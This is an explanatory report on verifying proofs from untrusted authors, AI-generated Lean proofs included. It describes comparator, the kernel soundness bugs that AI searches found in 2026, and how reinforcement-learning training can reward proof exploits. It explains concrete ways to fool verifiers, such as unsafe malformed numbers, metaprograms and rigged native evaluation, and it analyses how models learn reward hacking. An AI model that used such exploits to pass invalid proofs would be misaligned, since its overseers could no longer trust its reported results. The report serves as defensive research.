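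Up to Lean version 4.28, proofs by native evaluation depended on a blanket axiom called `Lean.trustCompiler`. Carneiro pointed out in 2025 that, despite its name, the axiom covered an unlimited set of replacement implementations as well as the compiler, and so was "pretty much useless" except for checking that a proof did not depend on it. A legitimate use of `bv_decide` and a rigged calculation added the same entry to the list of axioms a proof used. Carneiro built a rigged example in which printing the definitions also revealed nothing unusual. For a time, the list could even omit the entry, because the command that collected axioms did not follow references from one axiom to another. The Lean Language Reference records the fix.

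Version 4.29.0, released on 27 March 2026, introduced one axiom per native computation. Under the old method, the kernel called the compiler while checking the proof. Now the tactic compiles and runs the program before the kernel checks the proof, and if the answer is `true`, it adds an axiom stating just that result. For the example above, the axiom would be `isPrime 223 = true`. Breitner (2026) told users in *Heads up* that they could click the axiom's name to jump to the tactic that created it.

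This change took the call to the compiler out of the kernel and gave auditors a specific equation to examine, but it did not make the compiler more reliable. A suspicious reader can try to prove `isPrime 223 = true` by a slower method, which was not possible with a general assumption that the compiler works. Version 4.35.0, which was out by mid-October 2026, removed the old `Lean.trustCompiler` machinery.

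Isabelle also marks theorems that depend on `eval` as relying on an "oracle", its term for an outside source whose output the kernel accepts without checking. Rocq's list of assumptions omits `vm_compute` and `native_compute` because Rocq treats both as part of ordinary checking.

### Why another checker cannot confirm the result

An exported Lean proof does not contain the compiled code, and an independent kernel such as nanoda has no Lean compiler to produce it. With the older method, an external checker would therefore reach a step it could not perform. Since Lean 4.29, it finds an axiom instead, which it can only permit or refuse.

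The checker could in principle evaluate the program from its definition and confirm the equation, but authors generally choose native evaluation because that calculation is too slow or gets stuck. Including a copy of Lean's compiler in the checker would solve the speed problem, but the checker would then repeat the compiler's mistakes, so its agreement would be little evidence that the equation is true.

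This makes native evaluation poorly suited to proofs from an unvetted author, and the Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. It considers native evaluation generally trustworthy inside an honest tactic such as `bv_decide`, where the extra trusted code is large but fixed and vetted. A model that can write its own definitions and attach its own replacements can make a proof depend on other code.

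The simplest policy is to accept a proof only if it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, which tools such as comparator can check automatically. Banning the word `native_decide` would be weaker. Rothgang (2025), in *Linter for native_decide*, proposed an automatic warning against the tactic in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and Damiano Testa replied that the warning should perhaps look for the axiom instead, since the axiom makes the tactic risky. Listing forbidden axioms is no longer practical, because every native computation now creates a new axiom name. Permitting every name that contains `_native` would be worse. An exported axiom contains only a name and a statement, with no evidence that anyone ran a program, so a dishonest author could give a false assumption such a name.

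People do not always apply this policy. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) noted that nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-generated Lean code needs.

Forbidding native evaluation rules out some legitimate proofs, but the author can often restructure them to avoid it. One suggestion in the Zulip Chat Archive, which preserves Lean users' discussions, is to use native evaluation in a first draft and later replace it with something more trustworthy. A model could do the same while it searches and submit only the final version. The author can also run a slow search outside the prover and give the kernel evidence that it can check quickly. For example, to prove that a large number is not prime, fast untrusted code can look for two factors, and the kernel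 only needs to multiply them.

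## Checking a proof from an untrusted author

A Lean file is a program as well as a proof, because Lean runs some of the file's code while it processes the rest. The examples in *import Lean* start a shell, print a greeting and write to the disk as soon as Lean reaches them. Such code can also change what ≥ stands for in a theorem, add a theorem to Lean's records without giving the kernel a proof, or put malformed data in the memory the kernel reads. Even a kernel that applies every inference rule correctly does not protect against these tricks.

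### Honest and malicious proofs

The Lean Language Reference bases its advice on whether a proof is honest or malicious. A proof is honest if its author was trying to create a valid one. It may contain mistakes, including bugs in tactics, but no code that clearly serves only to bypass the system, such as the setting that turns off the kernel's check. Malicious code is deliberately written to mislead the user, exploit a bug or compromise the computer. The manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as malicious.

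The label "untrusted" is for choosing precautions before anyone has read the file, when nobody can rule out a bad one. It applies even though a model's proof is often perfectly good.

### Four levels of checking

The manual describes four checks, each stronger than the last. With any of them, a person must still decide whether the formal statement means what it should.

| Check | What it adds | What the user still trusts |
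|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof based on the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports | The authors of the file and of every imported library |
| `#print axioms` | Reveals unfinished proofs and extra axioms anywhere in the theorem's dependencies | The same authors' honesty |
| lean4checker | Sends the stored proofs through the kernel again | The format of the compiled files, and that no author is "very cunningly malicious" |
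| comparator | Compares the theorem with a trusted copy and checks the proof outside the reach of the author's code | The trusted copy, the sandbox, comparator itself, Lean's logic and at least one kernel |

Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. A theorem that relies on an unfinished lemma still gets its check marks, but `#print axioms` lists `sorryAx` among the theorem's axioms.

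lean4checker deals with theorems that never went through the kernel. Lean's programming features let a file add a theorem directly to the list of proved results, and replaying the stored proofs exposes it. But lean4checker has no record of what the author was supposed to prove. Among the known tricks that Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, listed was crashing Lean at just the right moment, so that the theorem is never added. lean4checker then finds nothing wrong, because the bad proof is not there to check.

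### Inside comparator

Comparator starts from two files. The challenge, which the user writes or inspects, states the theorem with `sorry` as its proof. The solution comes from the untrusted author and has to contain the same theorem with a real proof. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes roughly these steps:

1. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox that limits where the file's code can write.
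2. A separate program, lean4export, converts the compiled results into text. It also runs in a sandbox.
3. Comparator checks that the theorem statements match, along with every definition they use, directly or through other definitions.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms on a permitted list.
5. It sends the exported solution to the kernel, or to several kernels.

The third step catches the lookalike ≥ from the earlier section because comparator compares the definitions behind the symbols. It requires an exact match, so if the challenge about `Max` contains a ≥ a and the solution contains a ≤ a, comparator rejects the solution, even though the kernel treats the two as equal. An honest author then has to make a small edit, but comparator doesn't have to determine which differences are harmless.

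Henrik Böving, who wrote comparator, acknowledged in Rute's discussion that the original plan might let a solution alter a built-in definition that the challenge's statement did not use. If a solution redefined multiplication while the kernel kept its fast multiplication code, one product could again have two values. Comparator now always compares the built-in definitions that the kernel treats specially, even if the challenge does not use them.

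In October 2025 the comparison and checking logic took 176 lines, excluding the surrounding protection. That is small for this field, but the line count is a poor measure of the trusted base. For instance, the sandbox depends on the operating system, and comparator's instructions include a workaround for a known vulnerability in the sandbox.

The user must also follow the instruction not to build the solution outside the sandbox beforehand, because the solution's code could replace the theorem in the challenge file with an easier one.

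Some challenges leave a definition blank as well as a proof, for example when the task is to find out whether a conjecture is true. Such a challenge might ask for a statement A and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if A does. The intended answers for A are "true" and "false", but a solver can define A as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves a definition blank.

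Rute expected many challenges to contain mistakes and pointed out that many proofs never had one. A program could extract a challenge from the finished proof, but Böving called that an easy trap when the source is an AI, because the challenge is the one file that has to be trustworthy. Rute's other, better suggestion was to restate the theorem independently and then use the original work to prove the new statement.

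### The malformed number of January 2026

The export step stopped an attack that got past every weaker check. Hanson (2026) published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem on 4 January 2026 in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*. Its axiom list showed only one axiom, which is standard in Lean. The proof also passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, a community tool that compares a solution with a reference file much as comparator does, but reads Lean's compiled files directly.

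Lean's natural numbers start at zero. Hanson used an unsafe conversion to make Lean treat −4,294,967,296 as a natural number, then passed a definition containing it straight to the kernel. No sequence of legitimate operations produces such an object, and the kernel's fast arithmetic code gave inconsistent answers about it:

```
badNat ≤ 9223372036854775807     false
9223372036854775807 < badNat     false
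```

For actual natural numbers, exactly one of these must be true. The kernel evaluated both as false, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from this contradiction.

Comparator rejected the same file. When lean4export wrote the number out as text, it became 4294967296, an ordinary natural number. The first comparison is true for that number, so the proof that the comparison was false no longer passed.

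SafeVerify's developer published a fix less than six hours after Hanson's post. The tool was supposed to reject unsafe definitions, but it looked for them after a step that had already left them out. Böving thought the number was a distraction. Lean loads compiled files directly into memory and follows the addresses in them without checking where they lead. Someone could therefore craft a file whose addresses point to the wrong places. He argued that the only consistent defence is not to load such files at all.

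The SafeVerify developer wondered whether the kernel should catch malformed numbers itself. Böving answered that Lean's everyday kernel assumes well-formed data to run fast, and could not guard every memory access. He suspected that Rocq's kernel has the same weakness. This seems to me like sound engineering only if users know which checker they have run, and that is why comparator's text format matters. The receiving program builds its own objects from the text, so it never uses the author's objects.

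Export does not stop every attack. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), three of the five definite soundness bugs fixed in that August release could not affect users of comparator. The other two could still be exploited after export, and only a second kernel could protect against them.

In Hanson's discussion, Vlad Tsyrklevich asked why anyone outside the AI companies should care about a rigged proof. He worried more about attacks on personal computers, because reading a proof properly means running it in the editor, where its author's code could install a backdoor. Böving replied that automated competitions need a judge that people cannot trick, and that Lean's developers cannot answer every false claim on the internet one by one.

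Slowness is a more practical objection. In October 2025, comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a proof about an Erdős problem. Böving found that acceptable for a final verdict but guessed that training a model would need checks that take a second or less. Faster tools therefore skip some protection. Axiom Math's *verify_proof* trusts the Lean environment so that it can handle many proofs. Axiom Math acknowledges in the documentation that a creative adversary can make an invalid proof look valid, and directs users with untrusted code to slower tools that work in isolation.

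### Independent and verified kernels

Comparator's `--paranoid` option runs several kernels on the exported proof. Lean now ships with five kernels, and the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, compares them with many others. In late November 2026, the Arena's main tests included 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones.

| Kernel | Language | Verified | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted | Time to check Mathlib |
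|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | No | 97 | 150 | 34 minutes |
| nanoda | Rust | No | 97 | 148 | 16 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | Partly | 97 | 143 | 40 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | Yes | 94 | 144 | 17 minutes |
| con-ron | Rust | Yes | 94 | 144 | 10 minutes |

None of the five checkers accepted an invalid proof. lean4lean rejected seven valid ones. nanoda, con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict on the tests missing from their totals.

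"Verified" can mean quite different things when applied to a proof checker. *Lean4Lean* describes a formal account of Lean's type theory and a proof that parts of the checker's code are correct. The work also uncovered a soundness bug, which has since been fixed. The Lean manual calls con-leche and con-ron verified without stating the theorem. De Moura has written of a kernel with a consistency proof, which would mean that it never accepts a proof of False. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if Lean's full logic is consistent, Lean cannot prove that it is without some further assumption. A reader who wants to rely on such a proof should therefore look for that assumption.

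The MetaRocq project (formerly MetaCoq) has a type checker for the core of Rocq's logic. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* reports a proof that this checker follows a formal specification of the typing rules. During the work, the researchers found valid terms that Rocq's official checker rejected, and the developers fixed this in version 8.14. The proof assumes that computation in Rocq's logic always terminates, which cannot be proved within Rocq because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

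Candle, a version of HOL Light, is verified at a lower level still. Its developers used the prover HOL4 to show that every theorem Candle produces is true in the standard interpretation of higher-order logic. Candle runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, so the result applies to the machine code as well as the source. This kind of verification is easier for HOL Light than for Lean because HOL Light's logic is simpler.

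### When several kernels fail together

If two kernels each wrongly accept one false proof in a thousand, and their faults are unrelated, both will accept about one false proof in a million. This estimate is reasonable for accidental errors, but an author who searches for weaknesses needs only one false proof that both kernels accept. Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past two kernels by combining two unrelated bugs.

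Checkers that share code make the attacker's work easier. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a kernel that started as a copy of nanoda, so a false proof that exploits a mistake in the copied part would pass both. The sharing can also be less visible, as with lean4lean and con-leche, which are Lean programs and use the same runtime as the official kernel. One of the faults listed in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) was in that runtime and did not affect kernels built without it, which is a good reason to include nanoda or con-ron in the set of checkers. However, con-leche and con-ron probably share a design, so they may not be independent checks.

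Separately written kernels can contain the same mistake too. The same release fixed a bug that let the official kernel accept a false proof. The nanoda kernel also accepted that proof, although nanoda has a different author and is written in a different language. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have the bug.

One cause may be the lack of a complete specification. Breitner (2026) wrote in *Lean Kernel Arena* that developers of new kernels had little to guide them besides the official kernel's behaviour. Developers who learn the rules by reading the same program are likely to copy some of its mistakes or overlook the same unstated condition.

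In the Lean Kernel Arena's results, six kernels written in five languages accept the same invalid proof about nested inductive types. Some of the six appear to be versions of one another, but not all. The Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes one way to gain some independence. Kiota works out certain facts about inductive types itself, while other kernels take them from the exported file.

The Lean Kernel Arena had five kernels in February 2026 and 36 by late November. Nine of the 36 accepted at least one invalid proof. One of the nine, vow-lean-kernel, accepted two. According to the Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, this kernel is entirely the work of the AI agent Claude Code. A perfect score is encouraging but limited evidence, because anyone can download the tests and adjust a kernel until it passes them. The tests mainly show that a kernel avoids mistakes somebody has already thought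 of.

### Precautions for Dafny and Verus

Dafny and Verus normally produce no proof that a second kernel could check, so the last step of comparator has no direct counterpart, but most of the other steps do. A reviewer can keep the specification in a trusted file, compare it with the submitted version, and run the verifier in a sandbox with options that the author did not choose. The sandbox is especially important for Verus because Rust build scripts and procedural macros run their author's code during compilation.

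The reviewer also has to look for places where the author told the verifier to believe something without proof.

| What the author skips | Dafny | Verus |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a fact | `assume` | `assume`, `admit` |
| Proof of a lemma | A lemma without a body, often marked `{:axiom}` | `external_body` |
| Verification of code | `{:verify false}`, `{:extern}` | `external_body`, `assume_specification` |

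Dafny's `audit` command lists many of the places where a program assumes something without proving it, and would include a stray `assume false`. Verus has a `--no-cheating` option that rejects common ways of skipping a proof. Both serve roughly the same purpose as Lean's `#print axioms`, and both are more reliable than a text search, which can mistake a comment for code.

Banning all trusted declarations is often impractical because verified programs need them to call external code. The reviewer needs a list of permitted declarations, like comparator's list of permitted axioms, and has to read each entry.

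An audit finds only the assumptions that authors write down. If a submission exploits a false background axiom or a missing check inside Dafny, its source may contain nothing suspicious. Lean users can check the same exported proof with nanoda, but Dafny users who try a second solver would be giving it the same faulty formulas.

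## Soundness bugs that AI searches found in proof kernels in 2026

Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers fixed eight definite soundness bugs in the kernel or in the runtime beneath it. AI models had helped people find all eight. People also found soundness bugs in Rocq with AI help in March. In both provers, such bugs were found much faster than before.

### The record before 2026

The developers of Rocq (formerly Coq) keep a public list of critical bugs, *critical-bugs.md*. The copy supplied with version 8.20 goes back to version 8.0 of 2004 and has 49 entries for fixed bugs. That is more than two a year, compared with the usual estimate of about one. The list classes one more bug as "probably non exploitable". Some of the 49 were outside the kernel, for example in library axioms that clashed with the logic.

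| Part of Rocq | Fixed bugs |
|---|---|
| Computing with terms and comparing the results | 19 |
| Universe levels | 7 |
| Typing rules, including some termination checks | 6 |
| Axioms and specifications in libraries | 6 |
| Modules | 5 |
| Built-in access to the fields of a record | 3 |
| Side effects, unsafe settings and loading of compiled files | 3 |

Much of the code behind the largest group of bugs exists only for speed. In one of these bugs, different Rocq names could become the same OCaml name, which led native evaluation to confuse True with False. Another mixed up constructors in types with more than 256 of them.

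Many entries include an estimate of how likely people are to hit the bug by accident, ranging from "unprobable by chance" to "could be exploited by mistake". The second phrase describes a fault that Enrico Tassi found by running Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, on a large mathematics library. Rocq had left some universe constraints out of its compiled files. Paulson said he had never seen a second checker catch an error that had passed the prover's own kernel. This case comes close, but coqchk comes from the same developers as Rocq, and the list does not mention a false theorem.

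Six bugs were still open in that copy of the list. Because of two of them, the command that lists a proof's assumptions can fail to report that the author switched off a safety check. In both cases, coqchk rejects the resulting file.

Rocq's changelog lists at least three more inconsistencies fixed in version 9.1, in September 2025. All three were in the guard checker, the part of the kernel that decides whether recursive functions terminate.

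Lean's record was shorter, with only a few soundness bugs reported in Lean 4's kernel. *Lean4Lean* explains that an ordinary test suite is not much help with such bugs because they tend to be in poorly tested areas "because the developer did not even consider the error condition".

### Claude Opus 4.6 against Rocq and Lean

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False in Rocq and in three checkers for Lean. The model had hints from experts, and the experiment used roughly 72 hours of compute. It produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

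Searching for a proof of False suits a model because success is easy to recognise. If a checker accepts such a proof without extra axioms, the checker is certainly wrong. XDsmith, by contrast, could test Dafny's verifier only with programs whose correct result was known in advance.

VulnCheck, a company that catalogues software vulnerabilities, has published details of two bugs in Rocq's guard checker. It credits them to Stérin and Jonathan Brossard, and they presumably came from the March experiment. *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* concerns mutually recursive functions nested inside another recursive function. Rocq is more lenient with parameters that stay the same from call to call, but it identified them by checking only the calls each function made to itself, not the calls between functions. If no function called itself, Rocq treated every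 parameter as unchanging, even one that grew with each call.

The checker could then accept a function that never finishes and whose value equals its own successor. This is the same contradiction as the false Dafny axiom f(n) = f(n) + 1. The proof can be written in ordinary Rocq without axioms, plugins or unsafe settings, and Rocq's list of assumptions for it is empty.

VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* describes the second bug, in which a recursive function passes itself as an argument to another function. Rocq detected the resulting call if the other function was a plain definition, but not if it was also recursive. The advisory lists every version before 9.2.0 as affected, whereas the first bug dates only from version 8.20. Rocq (2026) released version 9.2.0, which fixes both bugs, on 30 March.

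A bug in nanoda shows that a simple mistake can make a checker unsound. When a checker reads an exported inductive type, it should work out the type's recursor rules itself and compare them with the rules in the file. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* describes a checker that accidentally compares the file's rules with themselves, and so accepts any rules. The test contains a proof of False that nanoda accepted until its developers fixed the bug. The bug may or may not be one of the two that Claude found.

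The searches found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel, but they were not equally hard, because the expert hints for Rocq were more precise. Part of the difference could also come from the design. Lean's kernel accepts recursion only through recursors, so it has no guard checker to attack.

### The July bug

Patrick Hulin found the first Lean bug of the summer with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The kernel normally checks that a definition or theorem has no free variables, meaning variables that nothing in the term introduces. According to VulnCheck's *Lean 4 before 4.32.2 Kernel Accepts Opaque Declaration*, the kernel skipped this check for opaque declarations, which are definitions that later proofs cannot unfold.

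A leftover variable acts like an unproved assumption, and that assumption may be False. The simplified kernel described earlier would have the equivalent bug if it recorded a theorem with nothing to the left of the ⊢ sign even though the proof still depended on an assumption.

Lean (2026) released the fix on 22 July in version 4.32.1, although VulnCheck lists 4.32.2 as the first safe version. Lean's developers number reports and fixes in one sequence. Hulin's report is 14484 and the fix is 14498, so at that month's pace the fix probably followed the report by a day or two.

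Only a metaprogram, which is Lean code that runs while Lean processes the file, could trigger this bug, and it had to run in the same process as the kernel. Lean's release notes point out that such a program could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways, and that the bug did not affect comparator. VulnCheck still gave it a severity score of 6.8, the same as for the Rocq bugs. That score seems too low for the Rocq bugs, since ordinary code can trigger at least one of them.

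### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The "disproof" contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

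On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug as issue 14576. De Moura writes that the developers pushed a fix one hour later. Version 4.32.2, also dated 28 July, contains the fix.

The official kernel mishandled nested inductive types. The type of trees that store their branches in a list is one example, because its definition mentions lists of trees. To process the definition, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with a temporary type. Some types take a parameter that their constructors never use. The replacement dropped this parameter, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of False.

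Lean's front end does check these parameters and would have rejected ordinary source code, but Kumar's metaprogram bypassed it.

nanoda checked the parameter too, but the outdated version had an unrelated bug. An expression that reads a field of a structure also names the type of that structure, and the old nanoda did not verify the name. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows how the two faults fitted together. The hidden expression tried to read a field of one structure from a value of a different one. The official kernel never looked at the expression, while nanoda looked at it and missed the mismatch.

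lean4lean would have been no help, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. Comparator on its own was no protection either. According to Lean (2026), the bug still worked after export, though a current version of nanoda would have caught it.

Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developers fixed it, about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that both reports came when they did because models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available. If the model had seen Chen's report, it needed to find only one new bug, which makes the false proof a less impressive demonstration. Either way, anyone who relies on a second kernel needs the current version of both.

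The false proof does not seem to have fooled careful readers. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 post, sets out a bet on whether a flawed AI-generated Lean proof will survive at least 48 hours of expert attention within a year. One of the two bettors says that Kumar published his proof "cheekily" to help launch a company that uses Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, and that anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see the cheat. The other says a reviewer can easily test the suspicious definition by writing it out as normal source code, which Lean's front end rejects.

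The Lean Kernel Arena now includes the bug in its permanent tests. Four months after the fix, its results showed that one of the 36 kernels, metalean-fast, still accepted the false proof.

### More bugs in August

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel for bugs with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. By 1 August, four days after Gopinathan's report, the developers had fixed everything the AI found. Lean (2026) briefly assesses each of the six fixes.

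| Fix | What was wrong | Soundness bug? | Affected comparator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14607 | The kernel did not check for free variables in some places | Possibly | No |
| 14608 | Recursive definitions could have inconsistent universe parameters | Not as far as anyone knows | Not stated |
| 14609 | A fault in the module system | Yes | No |
| 14613 | The kernel missed some universe expressions that may simplify to `Prop`, the universe of logical statements | Yes | Yes |
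| 14615 | The kernel did not simplify universe levels enough when handling inductive types | No | No |
| 14616 | Authors could choose names that clashed with the kernel's temporary types | Yes | No |

Triggering any of the six bugs required a metaprogram, and nanoda caught them all. Only number 14613 is both a definite soundness bug and a danger to people who check exported proofs with just the official kernel. Three soundness bugs in a few days was a lot for a kernel with Lean's record, though counting all six as soundness bugs would exaggerate the result.

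### Three more routes to False

Selsam then used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove False, which Lean's developers closed in version 4.34.0 on 14 September. The Lean Language Reference does not date the reports, so it is unclear how quickly the developers responded. All three methods need specially constructed input that ordinary source code does not produce.

The first, number 14806, was a soundness bug in how Lean's kernel reused the results of its equality test. The test was already known to sometimes accept α = β and β = γ but reject α = γ. To save time, the kernel stored the equalities it had established and grouped equal terms together. It could then accept α = γ because of earlier comparisons, although a fresh comparison would have failed.

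An OpenAI agent built two different proofs of False from this fault. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes the first. While generating a type's recursor, the kernel made what should have been the same comparison at two stages and got different answers. The recursor's type then included an induction hypothesis that its computation rule did not supply. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* describes the second proof, in which the kernel treated the same type as a logical statement in one context but not in another.

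In the published test results, nanoda and lean4lean rejected both proofs. Two other kernels, rpylean and nyaya, accepted the first. Lean's developers replaced the groups with a plain record of each pair of terms, so the answer no longer depends on what the kernel compared earlier.

Number 14807 also involved distinguishing statements from data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so the kernel must reject terms that read data out of a proof. Otherwise, a proof that contained `true` would equal one that contained `false`, and reading the data back would give `true = false`. The kernel therefore has to determine whether a type is a statement. When it could not, it treated the type as not a statement instead of rejecting the term.

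nanoda had the same fault, though lean4lean probably did not. The official kernel also contained a second copy of the faulty check, in the code for inductive types, which needed a separate fix.

The third route, number 14838, was in Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object in memory so that it can release the object when none remain. This count has 32 bits, and with enough references it overflowed, so the runtime could release memory that was still in use. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, someone could use this to prove False in the official kernel, though not in nanoda. The fix freezes any count that overflows.

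### What this means for small kernels

The later discoveries weaken Stérin's result for Lean as evidence that the kernel was sound. Lean 4.28.0, which 4.29.0 replaced on 27 March, accepts the Arena's tests for the Collatz bug and both versions of the equality bug. The official kernel in which Claude Opus 4.6 found nothing in March therefore very probably contained at least two soundness bugs, which people found within months with help from newer models. A search with today's models that finds nothing may also have missed bugs.

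Kernel length was also a poor guide to soundness. Claude found two proofs of False in nanoda and none in the official kernel, which may well be longer. A few years of use and bug fixes may matter more than a difference in length.

A kernel's contents seem to matter more. The eight Lean bugs involved inductive types, universe levels, fields of structures, opaque declarations, modules and memory management. None was a mistake in a basic rule such as ∧-introduction. Rocq's older list has a similar pattern, with most of the bugs in features that HOL Light's kernel leaves out. This is good evidence for Paulson's argument that developers should derive such features outside the kernel, but it doesn't prove that HOL Light is sounder, since nobody has published the results of a similar search of HOL Light.

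Removing features from the kernel does not fix bugs in the software it runs on. The overflowing reference count, the faults in old versions of GMP and the buffer overflow that a Claude agent found in April were all in code that isn't included in a count of kernel lines. The substring bug that Ilunga published was also below the kernel, although a proof could exploit it only through native evaluation. A much smaller kernel written in Lean would still have run on the runtime with the faulty reference count. Adding a second kernel written in another language protects against these bugs better than shortening the first.

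The eight Lean bugs posed little risk to honest authors. Each required a metaprogram or other specially constructed input, and no published account mentions a real theorem that depended on one of the bugs. Lean's front end, which is not part of the trusted computing base, happened to reject the bad definitions. Metaprograms can bypass the front end, so it gives little protection against a model with full access to Lean. Rocq users had less protection, because normal code could trigger the bug in nested recursive functions.

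It is not entirely clear how OpenAI's models found their bugs. One of the bettors in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* wonders whether some turned up while a model was being trained with rewards for proofs. Lean's notes attribute the three September discoveries to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests that people were looking for bugs on purpose.

### The searches nobody has published

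No one appears to have published an AI search of this kind for Isabelle, HOL Light, Dafny, Verus or Agda, another proof assistant based on dependent types. Once4All used a language model to help test the solvers Z3 and cvc5, but it generated random formulas and did not attack a complete verifier. The evidence from 2026 therefore covers only one of the two designs, and only two provers of that design.

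A comparable search of Dafny would not be hard to set up. The model could try to get Dafny to accept a lemma with no preconditions and the postcondition `false`. If Dafny accepted such a lemma with a complete proof, in a file with no assumptions or unverified code, that would be a soundness bug. The search would also exercise the heap axioms, recursion and "for all" statements that XDsmith's programs left out. The same test would work for Verus.

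Dafny's release notes also list eight soundness fixes, but those built up over more than a year of mostly ordinary development, whereas Lean's eight came from about two months in which people were using AI to attack the kernel. The equal counts therefore don't imply that the two tools are equally sound. Dafny has much more code, and an equally determined search could well find many more bugs in it, but nobody has published such a search.

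## What changes when a model searches for anything that passes

A model that keeps submitting proofs until one passes is searching for anything the checker accepts, including proofs that exploit soundness bugs, even if nobody asked it to look for them. How often it ends up with an invalid proof depends on how hard the theorem is and how good the checker is.

### The odds that an accepted proof is invalid

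Let h be the probability that an attempt is a valid proof, and e the probability that it is an invalid one that the checker accepts anyway, for whatever reason. The checker rejects everything else, and the model tries again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that attempt number k is the first to pass and is also invalid is (1 − e − h)^(k−1) · e. Adding this up over every k gives a simple ratio:

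```
P(first accepted proof is invalid)  =  e / (e + h)
```

The average number of attempts before one passes is 1/(e + h). For a checker with e at one in a million, the numbers look like this:

| Chance of a valid proof per attempt (h) | Chance that the first accepted proof is invalid | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 500,000 |
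| 1 in 10 million | 91% | 909,000 |
| 0 | 100% | 1 million |

The checker is equally good in every row. Cook's reassurance that a faulty proof would have to hit an unknown bug by luck means that e is small. That is enough when the model can prove the theorem fairly easily, but not when valid proofs are even rarer than faulty ones that pass by luck. Nobody knows h in advance, so a very long run of failures before a success is a reason to examine the success more closely.

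If the program is wrong, or the theorem false, h is zero and every accepted proof is invalid. Limiting the number of attempts gives some protection. With e at one in a million, 100 attempts at a false theorem have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an accepted proof, while a million attempts have a 63% chance. Budgets of that size are realistic. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 244 competition problems, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. That is about two million attempts if the model uses them all, enough to expect two invalid proofs to pass at that error rate.

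False theorems are also common in the collections researchers use. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, pointed out that ProverBench, a set of 325 problems released with DeepSeek's model, included some that were false as written and others with contradictory assumptions. Typical causes are division by zero and subtraction of natural numbers, where Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0.

### How training changes the odds

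The ratio treats e as fixed, but training can change it. Companies often train proof-writing models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. Ren and colleagues used 256 problems at a time, with 32 attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not.

The training method scores each of the 32 attempts at a problem by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 16 attempts pass, each of those scores 1. If only one passes, it scores about 5.6, and if none pass, the model learns nothing from that problem. Weighting rare successes more heavily is sensible for genuine proofs, because a rare proof of a hard theorem is worth learning from. But if the model cannot prove a theorem at all, training can reward only an exploit,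 and an exploit found in just one attempt gets the largest possible score.

An exploit is also easier to reuse than a proof. A valid proof of one theorem rarely proves another, although the skills behind it help. The same few lines of exploit may work on thousands of theorems, so training can reinforce them thousands of times. Training therefore tends to raise h, but e may rise faster once the model has found an exploit.

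Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method just described. They call the invalid share of accepted answers q, which is the same ratio as e/(e + h), and show that it grows whenever

```
(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N)  +  q · |s_H − s_G|²  >  0
```

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in which a small change to the model most increases the log probability of correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers, respectively. The first term is positive if learning to write correct answers instead of rejected ones also makes accepted wrong answers more likely relative to correct ones. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q, so exploits can make further exploits more likely. The first term can also be negative, and if it outweighs the second, the invalid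 share shrinks. The result assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer, and the condition can change as the model changes.

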